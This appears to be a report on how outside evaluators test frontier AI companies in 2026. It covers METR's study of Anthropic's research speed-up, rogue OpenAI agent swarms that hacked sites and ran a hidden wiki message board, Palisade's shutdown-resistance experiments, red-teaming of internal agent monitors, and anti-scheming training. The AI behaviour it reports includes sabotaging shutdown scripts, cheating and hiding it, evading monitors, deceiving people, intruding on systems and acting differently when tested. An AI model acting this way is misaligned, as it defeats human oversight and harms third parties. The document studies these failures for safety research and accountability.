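OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published text, though the two sides usually agreed on wording that described what was missing. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought, and OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the published one. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident influenced their judgment calls during drafting and redaction. On the same day, OpenAI published its own account, which the investigators had not seen in advance and were not responsible for checking.

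### How fast is AI speeding up research at Anthropic?

The remaining investigation was about the pace of AI development. If AI is already helping a company build better AI, each generation may arrive sooner than the last, and the company will have less time to find problems in it. A company's own published measures can give very different impressions of this pace. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported an eightfold increase in the lines of code each engineer produced per day, but conceded that this almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity. In its August 2026 risk report, as described in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed.

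In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and objected that a staff survey on model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The survey had a small sample and coarse questions, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys of this kind. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration at an earlier stage.

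According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent a little over 11 weeks at Anthropic, ending on October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Its staff interviewed around 15 employees and, this time, could review internal data themselves. The data covered benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze data.

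METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It compared how fast the score had risen before and after October 2025.

| What METR estimated | Pace compared with the earlier period | Uncertainty |
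|---|---|---|
| Overall judgment | about 2 times | 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise METR |
| Growth of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 times (95% confidence interval) |
| The same index under other choices of analysis | no single figure | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index calculated with all developers' models | 1.4 times | none given |

A figure of 1.9 means that Anthropic made nearly two years' progress, at the old rate, in one year. The drop to 1.4 is a weakness, and METR offered two possible explanations for it. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The lowest figure in the table, 1.1, would mean almost no acceleration.

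METR's tentative guess was that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably played a part in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute did not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. He also notes that Anthropic limited what METR could see of its internal systems and unreleased models, and that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Research also involves choosing which problems to work on, and a faster rise in benchmark scores is weak evidence of improvement at that.

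Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized the finding without these qualifications, saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public risk report with the private version. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes Anthropic as less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been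 more informative than "less than two."

Anthropic's public statement was not false. Its figure and METR's headline estimate also measure different things. Anthropic compared the pace of its research with what it would be without AI, while METR compared the pace in two periods, whatever caused the difference. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, then AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier rate, which is also below two. But Anthropic's staff were already getting some help from AI in the earlier period, so a comparison with no AI at all would give a higher number. Given this uncertainty, nobody can say with confidence whether the true figure is above or below two, and Anthropic left that out of its public statement.

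In the companion review, METR applied this evidence to Anthropic's formal claims. It judged that the risk in July was low and that the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold for automated R&D. These judgments are consistent, because an early warning threshold should be crossed before the danger arrives. The review still matters because a company's policy depends on noticing when its models cross such a threshold, and METR, an outsider with access to the private evidence, was less sure than Anthropic that the models had not crossed it.

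Readers cannot retrace how METR reached its conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is a serious reason, since a competitor would most like to know how a company speeds up its research. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly where the gaps are.

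METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. So another expert might have weighed it differently, but the redactions prevent anyone outside from trying.

### What tests of a finished model would have missed

The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to sell, so a pre-release evaluation would never have covered it. The behavior also required many agents. An evaluator who runs a model on a few dozen tasks, one agent at a time, would not see hundreds of agents divide up work, hand over notes and take risks for one another. METR's estimate of the pace of research at Anthropic and its judgment about opportunity at the four companies depended on information that evaluators cannot get from a model alone, such as how the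 companies monitor their agents and how quickly their internal scores are rising.

METR has since built its plans around this kind of work. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR proposes that developers work with it on three subjects: misbehavior inside the company and whether training may be hiding something worse, whether agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up research.

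Tests of finished models did give some warning. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR caught the model hiding exploits in its submissions to learn about the tests that would grade it. The agents in July were after the same kind of thing on a larger scale. METR dates the evaluation June 26, the same day that, by OpenAI's account, an agent inside the company first gained administrator access to the system where other agents were already leaving messages.

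## What can outsiders find without a company's cooperation?

The six-day investigation at OpenAI did not cover whether the Hugging Face attack was part of a broader pattern. Nine days after the investigators published, four other researchers described an earlier incident of the same kind, which they had reconstructed from a public wiki. They needed no agreement with OpenAI, and the company had no say in what they wrote. Other outsiders have similar freedom when they test models that any customer can use or anyone can download, or check whether companies keep their published promises.

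### Testing the models that customers use

In August 2026, Transluce published a test of how chatbots respond to people in a mental health crisis. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of models released between May 2024 and July 2026. The simulated users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and Transluce measured 14 kinds of behavior in the replies.

Newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide explicitly or to reinforce delusions. But Axios' *Study* (2026) reported that most were still too willing to help with a farewell note or a story about suicide when the user's distress should have been apparent. Increasingly, a single reply contained both help and harm, such as urging the user to seek support and then supplying the note anyway. A test that only checked whether the model mentioned a crisis line would have counted such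 a reply as safe.

The companies did help with parts of this study. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real chats and sent Transluce anonymized patterns, which made the simulated users more realistic. Those two companies and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce special access to study how their chatbot apps differ from the APIs that most evaluators test. An outsider could have run the conversations without this help, but would have had to guess how people in crisis write to a chatbot. The difference between app and API is easier to study without a company's help. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared the two in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, because people talk to the app but researchers almost never test it.

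In the best-known experiment of this type, in May 2025, Palisade Research gave models basic math problems. After the third, Palisade warned each model that its machine would shut down when it requested the next one. Palisade had instructed the models, "If that happens, please allow yourself to be shut down." According to TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts*, three OpenAI models sabotaged the shutdown script anyway: codex-mini in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in seven and o4-mini in one. Models from Anthropic, Google and xAI allowed the shutdown in every run that included the instruction.

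Researchers at Google DeepMind objected that the instructions were ambiguous. A model told to finish a set of problems and also to allow a shutdown has conflicting instructions. If it disables the shutdown script, the cause might be a mistake about which instruction takes priority rather than a drive to survive.

Palisade Research's *Shutdown resistance* tested clearer instructions. The strictest version told the model to allow the shutdown even if the task was unfinished, and to put this above "literally any other instruction." Clearer instructions reduced the sabotage, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still disabled the shutdown script, so ambiguity probably explains only part of the behavior.

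A reader of the forum version, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, offered another explanation in a comment. These models learn by solving problems that a program grades automatically, and they may act as if a hidden program would still grade their answers. This would explain the sabotage even if the models had no wish to stay switched on. In the Hugging Face incident a year later, agents similarly spent days trying to satisfy a scorer that OpenAI was not using.

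Palisade's follow-up, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026), covered 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. Some models interfered with shutdown up to 97% of the time, even when explicitly instructed not to. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all sometimes resisted, so the behavior was no longer confined to OpenAI's models. Wording still made a large difference. Models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, even though the system prompt normally takes priority over a user's message.

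All three of those models date from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about the models on sale in late 2026. But the episode shows how research on public models can be corrected. Palisade's critics could question the wording because they could read it, and anyone with an account could try a different one. The dispute over causes is hard to settle from outside, because however many prompts researchers try, they can't see what the model's training rewarded.

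### Testing models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model, read all of its reasoning and train it further. The developer can't cut off a tester by closing an account.

METR evaluated Chinese models this way in 2025. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) covered 83 tasks and put the model's 50% time horizon at about 30 minutes. The model programmed well but struggled to act as an agent, and its results depended heavily on the harness. METR did not train the model further for agent work, but speculated that doing so would have made little difference.

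A few weeks later, METR ran 76 tasks on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. R1 did slightly better than OpenAI's o1-preview on general tasks, roughly level with the best models of September 2024, but was only comparable to the older GPT-4o on AI research tasks. METR concluded in *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) that the best models with public weights were about seven months behind the frontier on its tasks, but cost between a fifth and a twenty-eighth as much. In June 2025, METR tested six DeepSeek and Qwen models and again found a lag, with the mid-2025 DeepSeek models having about the same autonomous abilities as frontier models from late 2024.

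When a frontier AI company puts safeguards around a dangerous ability, this lag is a rough guide to how long it will take before people can download a model with the same ability and remove its safeguards. But a poorly designed harness would make the lag look longer than it is.

METR lists no evaluations after June 2025 that were done without company involvement. It now concentrates on questions about companies' internal systems, which outsiders cannot answer by downloading a model's weights.

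### Traces on public websites

Agents that use the internet leave records on other people's servers. After the Hugging Face attack, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen searched for such records and found DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German site for web developers that agents had turned into a message board.

*OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agents began posting links on DseWiki on May 24. They were apparently working on timed web research tasks, and they left each other answers. A human moderator cleaned up on June 2, but the agents made about 13,000 edits in the week starting June 16. When they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ." Activity stopped on June 22, apart from a last burst in early July.

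Nothing on the wiki showed who ran the agents, but researchers found a clue in public server logs, which recorded repeated visits by OpenAI employees after the message board appeared, according to Gizmodo's *Another Rogue OpenAI Agent Swarm Went Undisclosed*. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, reports that the company did not disclose when it had learned of the wiki. OpenAI argued that the episode was similar to misalignment it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such incidents.

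Later that month, Transluce and several collaborators found more activity in the records of urlquery.net and Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive. Agents had used a feature of the archive to send requests to other sites and retrieve data. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes two crude, unsuccessful hacking attempts, one on a US Department of Education database and one on Canada's national library and archives. The researchers found no case in which agents obtained non-public information. Canada said it had no indications that its systems were compromised (BNN Bloomberg, *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says*, 2026).

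This method is weak at attribution. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* names the MiniMax, GLM and Grok models that tried to get around registration and bot checks on a US environmental agency's site, but it lists the model and operator as unknown in two other cases. Researchers who can't name the operator can warn website owners, but they can't hold a company to account. The method also finds only agents that left public records, so it can't show how common such behavior is.

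### Grading companies on what they publish

The nonprofit Future of Life Institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI, and grades AI companies twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3 from company documents, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey on topics such as whistleblowing, outside testing and internal deployment.

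Seven outside experts then read the evidence and graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew best. They decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the domain grades.

| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Information sharing | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
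| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B- | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B- | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | D- | F | No |

The five companies with the highest grades are also the five that answered the survey. This could be because safer companies are more open, but openness also raises the grade directly, since information sharing is one of the six domains and answering the survey is one of that domain's indicators. The institute concedes that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are true. It also keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't see how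 much the experts disagreed.

Some indicators reward a company's political positions, such as whether it has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. A company with excellent tests could lose credit for rejecting that call. The index is therefore a better guide to which companies behave as the institute and its experts would like than to which model is most dangerous. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautioned that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform.

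The index is more reliable when its reviewers compare a company's old promises with its new ones, because anyone who has both versions of a policy can check the finding. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if they approached certain danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treated this as the main news in the report.

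The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, does this kind of comparison continuously. In February 2025 it rated companies on the promises they made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and its Watchtower dashboard now tracks changes to their safety policies and apparent violations. The group's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that when a commitment conflicts with releasing a model, companies usually choose the release.

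The Midas Project's most serious accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI classified as posing a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI's safety framework required extra safeguards at that level and that the company had released the model without them. Fortune (2026) explained that such a release could have been illegal, because a California law in force since January requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

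According to Controlplane Labs' *They asked for regulation*, OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy, which this one lacked, and conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project could find the discrepancy by reading public documents. To judge the reply, it would also need good evidence about the model's autonomy, much of which was inside OpenAI.

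### What outsiders gain and what they miss

OpenAI asked to see the DseWiki findings before publication, and Reuters and the researchers refused. Transluce will have less freedom in its pilot inside OpenAI, because it has agreed not to publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. When it works from outside, Transluce follows its own *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, under which it warns a developer in advance about security vulnerabilities that could soon cause harm and that the developer can fix. Most of the problems Transluce studies are behavioral flaws, a separate category.

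Other people can also check outsiders' work. The DseWiki researchers released their data, and Willison turned it into a searchable public database on the day the story broke. Readers of METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic can't check it that way. Outsiders also have less reason to protect a relationship with the companies they study. METR avoided comparing the four companies that gave it access, while the Future of Life Institute ranked nine companies and gave three of them an F.

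Outsiders miss most of what happens before a release, including prototypes like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Companies often withhold a model's raw chain of thought from customers, which makes it harder to tell a confused model from a deceptive one. Outsiders can see the raw chain of thought of some models by running their published weights, but the weights don't include the training data or the developer's reasons for releasing the model. The institute could not grade how well companies protect their weights from theft, because companies rarely disclose their protections.

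Company decisions are the hardest to see. The server logs showed that OpenAI employees had visited DseWiki, but not what they did next. Anonymous sources told Reuters that some researchers wanted to investigate further and that colleagues, including some on the legal team, suppressed the effort. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation, and outsiders can't tell from the public records who is right.

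## Do companies change anything because of these findings?

OpenAI confirmed the DseWiki incident only after Reuters had reported it, so the press fairly clearly caused that disclosure. Few other changes are so easy to trace. After an evaluator reports a problem, a company might fix it, hold back or retrain a model, or rewrite a policy. The report might also influence the company indirectly, through journalists, lawmakers or investors. But the company might have made any of these changes anyway. The best evidence of an evaluator's influence is that the company did not know about the problem beforehand, or knew and had no plan to act.

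### Repairs to monitoring systems

In early 2026, METR's David Rein spent three weeks testing the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents and found several ways agents might escape notice. According to METR (2026), Anthropic had patched some of the flaws by March, when METR described the exercise. It fixed one within 24 hours of its discovery, so the discovery very likely prompted the fix. METR also gave Anthropic a 26-page report, examples of covert attacks by agents and a small test set, which it expected to be useful for further improvements. But Anthropic already had other security work in progress, which Rein expected to make one of the dangers he described unlikely, so not every later improvement can be attributed to METR.

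Rein and Redwood's Adam Kaufman then spent July 21 to August 11 at OpenAI and found that its agents could also have avoided monitoring in several ways. OpenAI's response sounded more complete than Anthropic's. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, Reuters reported in *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026), but METR had not evaluated that claim. OpenAI has also widened its monitoring, which did not cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, when the exercise began. In October, OpenAI wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

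It is harder to say how much of this METR and Redwood caused. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI staff had spotted one of the gaps before the review and fixed it during the review. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) covers the system as it stood on and before July 21 and does not evaluate changes that OpenAI was already making. OpenAI also announced the Hugging Face incident on July 21, and that incident gave it a strong reason to watch its agents more closely even without the review.

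OpenAI would surely have improved its monitoring that summer anyway. The outsiders' contribution was probably more specific. They found previously unknown vulnerabilities and described them in a 61-page internal report for OpenAI's researchers and security staff. Without the exercise, OpenAI might have built a broader monitoring system with the same vulnerabilities. Nobody outside the company has confirmed that they are fixed. Security testers often return to check a client's repairs, and a second visit here would cost little.

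### Release and training decisions

A delayed or canceled release would be stronger evidence of influence, because it costs a company money and gives its competitors time. The best-known case that comes close is from 2025, when Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found that it deceived people at very high rates when deception would help it reach a goal. Apollo wrote that it would "advise against deploying this model either internally or externally." Apollo had seen the model try to write self-spreading computer viruses, invent legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. Many of the test scenarios were extreme, and Apollo thought the attempts would probably have failed in practice.

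Anthropic published this advice in the system card for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it released a later version of the model. It said Apollo's results were largely because the early version too readily followed harmful instructions in its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. Anthropic said it had since fixed this.

Anthropic did not release the version that Apollo warned about, so in a narrow sense it followed the advice. But companies expect to change early versions, and Anthropic had seen the same fault in its own tests, so it probably would have corrected the fault without Apollo. Anthropic also relied on its own assessments to conclude that the final version was acceptable, so the public never learned whether Apollo would have withdrawn its objection. The advice most clearly affected what the public knew, because Anthropic published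 Apollo's recommendation not to deploy the early version when it could have left it out.

OpenAI's response to a review of its gpt-oss models is better documented. OpenAI published the models' weights in August 2025, and a company can't recall weights once people have downloaded them. Before the release, OpenAI trained versions of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate the worst that a malicious user could do. METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed this method.

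In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI reported that the reviewers made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had labeled most urgent. It added training data, ran a new test with questions the model could not have seen, and replaced an outdated virology test with the current version. METR published its own summary of its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up that October.

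OpenAI itself linked the changes to the reviewers' requests, which is good evidence that the requests caused them. The numbers cover all three reviewers, so they don't show how much of METR's advice OpenAI followed. OpenAI declined half of the recommendations, including three urgent ones. Some of those may have been impractical in the time available, and declining advice with a published explanation is better than ignoring it. The changes OpenAI described improved the evidence for the release but didn't alter the decision to go ahead, although worse results from the better tests could have altered it.

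Apollo has also worked with OpenAI on how models are trained. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from both organizations tried to teach models not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They gave the models written principles against such behavior and trained them to reason about those principles before acting. In test situations that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

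Those are very large reductions, but the models may have behaved well partly because they knew they were being tested. After the training, they mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in an evaluation. When the researchers changed a model's reasoning to make it more aware of being tested, it took fewer covert actions, and when they made it less aware, it took more. The 0.4% therefore likely underestimates how often o3 would take covert actions in ordinary use. Some serious failures also remained after training.

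The study shows that an outside evaluator can help a company develop a safety technique, which is a different kind of influence from catching a fault. It doesn't show that OpenAI went on to train its products with the technique. Ordinary training may even work against it. In later joint work, Apollo Research and OpenAI found that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favor what a grader prefers over what the user asked for. To act on that result, a company might have to change how it trains its models to do useful work, which would be far more expensive than adding a set of principles.

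OpenAI made its most disruptive decisions in 2026 after it found problems itself. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks because staff had seen failures that its pre-release tests missed. It created new tests, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring before restoring limited access. The journalist Alex Heath, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, reported that OpenAI also paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment."

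These pauses interrupted work OpenAI wanted to do, and each time it cited the behavior of its own models. Outside evaluators may have added to the concern, since METR had reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol frequently cheated. But companies seem to respond more to their own experience with a misbehaving model than to an outsider's warning.

Evaluators may have had little effect on releases because they arrive late. Employees use a model for weeks or months before an evaluator gets ten days with a nearly finished version. By then, the company has announced or planned a launch, and most changes are harder to make than they would have been earlier. Companies might listen more to someone who raised the same concern in the middle of training. Apollo Research makes a related argument for placing evaluators inside companies. It points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures, including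 how it responds to worrying behavior, as much as on the model.

### The spread of responsible scaling policies

METR may have had its largest influence on written policy. In September 2023, while still called ARC Evals, it published a description of what it called responsible scaling policies. In such a policy, a company states in advance what level of AI ability it can handle safely with its current protections. It tests its models as they improve, and if a model passes that level before stronger protections are ready, the company stops deploying or scaling up its models until they are.

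Anthropic had published the first policy of this kind a week earlier and thanked ARC Evals for helping develop it. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. By February 2025, METR listed eight companies with published safety policies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

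The evidence that METR influenced Anthropic is strong, because Anthropic acknowledged the help. The evidence is weaker for the other companies, because governments were also pressing companies for safety policies. Britain asked leading companies to publish theirs before its AI summit in November 2023, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to write policies with thresholds for severe risks. Several of the eight published their policies only after that promise. METR probably had more effect on what the policies contained than on whether companies published them, because a government could ask for a safety policy without knowing what to put in it, and ARC Evals already had a design.

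The companies have kept the design, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that four of them have weakened or dropped its most demanding part, the pledge to pause. That pledge gave the original proposal its force, because a threshold that doesn't require a company to stop mainly commits it to paying attention.

A company can usually rewrite a policy it wrote itself, and an evaluator can do little more than object. But these voluntary policies have had a lasting effect. California now requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and legislators would have been unlikely to write that law if no company already had a framework.

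### Testimony to the Senate

On September 30, 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, and Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) wrote that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems." He could provide much of it because METR had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, which became the hearing's central example, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Painter told the senators that the attack was "just an offshoot" of the agents' more ambitious effort to cheat and hide the cheating. Without the investigation, the senators would have had to rely mostly on OpenAI's version of events, and Altman had declined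 to appear.

According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Hobbhahn recommended mandatory evaluations by outsiders inside the companies, both while companies develop models and while they use them internally. He also wanted developers to preserve the chain of thought, so that people can still follow a model's reasoning. According to Liu, Senator Ruben Gallego asked how soon AI systems might start to communicate in ways that people can't reliably follow, and Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months." He explained that researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason in language that was not entirely English and that people could not fully understand.

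Some of the most striking numbers in Hobbhahn (2026), *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, come from Anthropic rather than from Apollo's own tests. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude leads 26% of the company's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Evaluators can influence lawmakers partly by explaining what the companies have already published.

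The day after the hearing, its Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley had announced his plan the day before the hearing, so the testimony alone does not explain the bill. Two weeks earlier, he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were already pressing congressional leaders for a vote on a separate AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). That bill would require the Department of Energy to set up a program to test advanced AI.

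More proposals came a week after the hearing. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes a bill by Representative Lori Trahan that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Law360) reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework for catastrophic AI risks the same day. Both proposals probably took more than a week to write, so the testimony is unlikely to have been the main cause.

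The liability bills also differ from the mandatory evaluations Hobbhahn had requested, because they would make companies pay after harm occurs, while evaluations are meant to find problems first. The two could reinforce each other if companies let evaluators in to reduce their risk of being sued. But the bills won't bind companies unless they become law, and several Republicans on the subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China than about either approach.

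OpenAI also faced pressure in court. The day before the hearing, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued the company over the Hugging Face incident. It asked a California court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit." OpenAI had disclosed the incident itself in July, so the suit could have been filed without any evaluator's involvement. METR and Redwood added details about how many agents took part and what the agents were trying to do.

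Investors could press companies too, but there is no well-known case in which one forced a change because of an evaluator's report.

### Do companies publicize only what they can fix?

A skeptic could explain much of this record without assuming that evaluators have any power over companies. A company invites outsiders to examine something it is willing to improve, fixes what they find and then lets the results be published. It appears open and responsive while giving up little. Since a company can often block publication or decline to take part, the public would seldom hear about a problem that the company was unwilling or unable to fix.

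The monitoring exercises fit this explanation well. Both companies could patch software flaws without delaying a product. METR judged that none of the flaws at Anthropic severely undermined the major claims in the company's sabotage risk report, so Anthropic did not have to retract its main conclusions. OpenAI already had repairs to announce when METR published. The Opus 4 case fits too, because Anthropic could already say it had corrected the fault when it disclosed the advice.

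Companies evidently also accept some criticism that they can't quickly answer. Anthropic let METR publish its critical October review of the misalignment case in the company's risk report, although a weak argument takes more than a day to fix and is embarrassing for a company that markets itself on safety. OpenAI published a count showing that it had turned down half of the advice it received on gpt-oss. But the companies have not clearly given up anything valuable because of such criticism. There is no well-known case in which a company abandoned a finished model because an independent evaluator advised it to.

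Companies might ignore an evaluator's advice not to release a model, or evaluators may not yet have found good reason to give such advice. METR has mostly concluded that the models it tested were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, so the companies could release them without overruling it. Companies will face a harder test when an evaluator concludes that a finished model is too dangerous to release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even evaluators inside the companies "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

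## What do terms of service and the law stop researchers from doing?

When a company invites evaluators to test its model, they work under a negotiated contract with its own confidentiality terms. Anyone else who tests a commercial model must open an account and accept the same terms of service as other customers. Much of safety testing would breach those terms.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT and the company's other services for individuals, forbid users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations." This rules out jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions. The terms also forbid collecting output automatically, so a researcher may not use a script to put a thousand test questions to ChatGPT. Users may not use the output to develop competing models. The terms make no exception for research, and OpenAI's *Europe Terms of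 Use* contain the same prohibitions.

Most large tests use the API, which falls under OpenAI's business terms, and these are somewhat less restrictive for researchers. Customers may extract data through the API, so researchers can use scripts. OpenAI also lets customers use its models' output to train a model that only sorts or classifies data, provided they don't distribute that model. A nonprofit could therefore build a classifier to pick out harmful answers, but couldn't share it with other researchers.

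Other rules concern subject matter. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibit, among other things, using its services to develop weapons or facilitate suicide. A researcher who asks for a nerve agent recipe to test whether the model refuses is not developing a weapon, but an automated filter processes only the request, so it can't distinguish the researcher from someone who is.

Anthropic and Google have similar rules. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 prohibits jailbreaking a model to get harmful output without Anthropic's authorization. Google's general terms, as revised in 2024, prohibit jailbreaking and adversarial prompting outside Google's own safety and bug testing programs, although its policy on generative AI allows exceptions for educational and scientific purposes. OpenAI makes its exceptions through separate programs, mainly bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting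 flaws. At all three companies, researchers need the company's permission to be sure that testing its models for flaws is within the rules.

### What could happen to a nonprofit that tests a public model

Suppose a nonprofit wants to know how often a commercial model will help someone make a dangerous pathogen. It opens an API account, sends several thousand questions, and rewords the ones the model refuses until it answers some of them. It then publishes the failure rate but withholds the dangerous answers.

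The most likely bad outcome for a researcher is an account suspension after the company's software flags their questions. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often. It repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its images plagiarized existing work, without warning or explanation. A suspension can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and the company may also block their credit card and email address.

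Nobody knows how common this is. Longpre and colleagues withheld the details of most cases to protect the researchers, and they described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. A suspension could interrupt all the nonprofit's other work on the same company's models. OpenAI lets users appeal to its support team, but its consumer terms limit its liability to $100 or the past year's payments, whichever is greater, so a user it bans by mistake has little to gain from a legal claim.

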